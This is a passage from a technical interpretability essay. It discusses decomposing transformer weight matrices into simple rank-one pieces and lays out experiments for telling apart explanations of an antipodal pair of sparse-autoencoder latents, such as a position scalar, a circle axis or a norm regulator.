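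Another approach decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the reasoning that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, we should look for them there. In Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, each weight matrix is approximately a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

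Each piece reads the activation vector along one direction, v, and writes its output along another, u. The pieces are trained so that only a few are necessary on any given input. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the most damaging combination to remove.

This should prevent the splitting that occurs in SAEs. Suppose one piece, M, does the same job in ten contexts. A decomposition could use ten copies of M, one for each context, but the pieces must add up to the original weights, so it would need an eleventh piece equal to −9M. In any one context, removing the other nine copies and the eleventh piece leaves M, which is correct. Removing only the nine copies leaves M − 9M = −8M, which ruins the output. The adversary can find this combination, so training would penalize the split. By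 the same reasoning, the method should not divide a dense signal among rarer pieces, as an SAE with a frequency penalty might.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report less splitting than in transcoders and say that many pieces in the attention layers span several heads. Because the pieces show which directions the model reads, they could help find the true axes of a dense subspace. They could also reveal a norm regulator, since removing a piece that writes into ignored directions still changes the output. But a list of pieces doesn't show what the activations along each direction mean.

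Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) apply a similar approach to the much larger Qwen3 8B in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They tie each piece of the weight decomposition to the activation features it reads or writes, arguing that the decomposition is otherwise not unique. If the method represents those features as sparse directions, it could bring back the assumption that weight decomposition might have avoided.

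### An antipodal pair active on 40% of tokens

Suppose an SAE has two latents with opposite directions, v and −v. Each fires on 20% of tokens and they never fire together, so the pair is active on 40%. Before testing what the pair represents, we should measure s = v·x on every token, because the latents' thresholds may hide small values. If s is Gaussian with mean zero, and one latent fires only when s is more than 0.84 standard deviations above zero and the other only when it is more than 0.84 below, the pair is active on 40% of tokens even though the signal is always present.

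The table gives an experiment for each of five candidates.

| Candidate | Experiment | Result in its favour | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position scalar | Add neutral words since the last period | s shifts with distance whatever the topic, and editing s changes when the model ends the sentence | One axis of a curved position feature |
| Axis of a circle | Find a second coordinate t and rotate in the plane | The output moves through the values in order | Separate features whose directions form a ring |
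| Context slot | Swap the order in which a text introduces two topics | The sign of s follows the order, and swapping it on earlier tokens swaps the model's answers | A fixed property such as "introduced second" that the model uses as a tag |
| Mixture of sparse features | Train a wider SAE with more active latents, then subtract the features it finds | s disappears, and the features have separate effects | A dense summary of those features |
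| Norm regulator | Remove s with the final RMSNorm denominator free, then frozen | Most of the effect on entropy disappears when frozen, and s tracks misplaced confidence | A position signal that also affects length |

On a circle, s and t can be uncorrelated even though they depend on each other. If the radius is 1, t is ±0.8 when s is 0.6, and ±0.6 when s is 0.8. Since s determines the size of t but not its sign, we should look for a direction whose squared coordinate depends on s². If an SAE represents the circle with one pair for each axis, the two pairs would also be active on nearly the same 40% of tokens.

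Editing s alone gives a further test. If s were a position scalar, the same edit should shift the position the same way on every token. On the weekday circle, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Changing the horizontal coordinate to −0.62 moves Tuesday forward to halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, but moves Sunday back to halfway between Friday and Saturday.

A norm regulator's effect on confidence depends on the usual value of the ignored component. Suppose the rest of the vector has length 10. If the usual value is 0, deviations of 5 and −5 from it both give a total length of 11.2, so both latents should make the model less confident. If the usual value is 10, the same deviations give lengths of 18.0 and 11.2, compared with 14.1 normally, so one latent lowers confidence and the other raises it. An ordinary direction that affects the logits can also produce either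 pattern, so the test with a frozen denominator is still needed.

Position and confidence are easy to confuse because a model often has less context early in a text. Repeating a passage can separate them. A signal for the distance from the last period has the same values in both copies, but a confidence signal should change in the second copy, where the model's predictions are much more certain. If s responds to both distance and repetition, the test rules out neither explanation.

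The experiment with topics can also fail to decide between two explanations. If the sign of s always depends on the subject matter, however the text introduces it, s is more likely to represent a fixed property than a slot. If the sign depends on the order of the topics, but swapping it on earlier tokens doesn't change the model's answers, s may record order without binding anything.

A mixture of sparse features is the hardest explanation to rule out. Suppose s disappears when we subtract 30 legal features that a wider SAE found. The model could still use their sum as a signal that the text is legal. To test this, we could change s while keeping the 30 readouts fixed. If the output changes as it would for legal text, later layers use the sum itself. This edit is possible only if v isn't a combination of the 30 readout directions. If v is such a combination, describing s as one signal or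 as a mixture of 30 features may be equivalent.

Sun and colleagues used the steering and frozen-normalization tests on different groups of latents, so we don't know how many pairs would pass both. Passing both could mean that one signal has two functions, or that the SAE has rotated the axes so that s is, for example, an equal mixture of sentence position and confidence. Retraining the SAE with other seeds could help distinguish these cases. If v returns every time, it is reasonable to test it on its own. If only the surrounding subspace returns, we should also test other directions in it, because one might respond only to position and another only to confidence.
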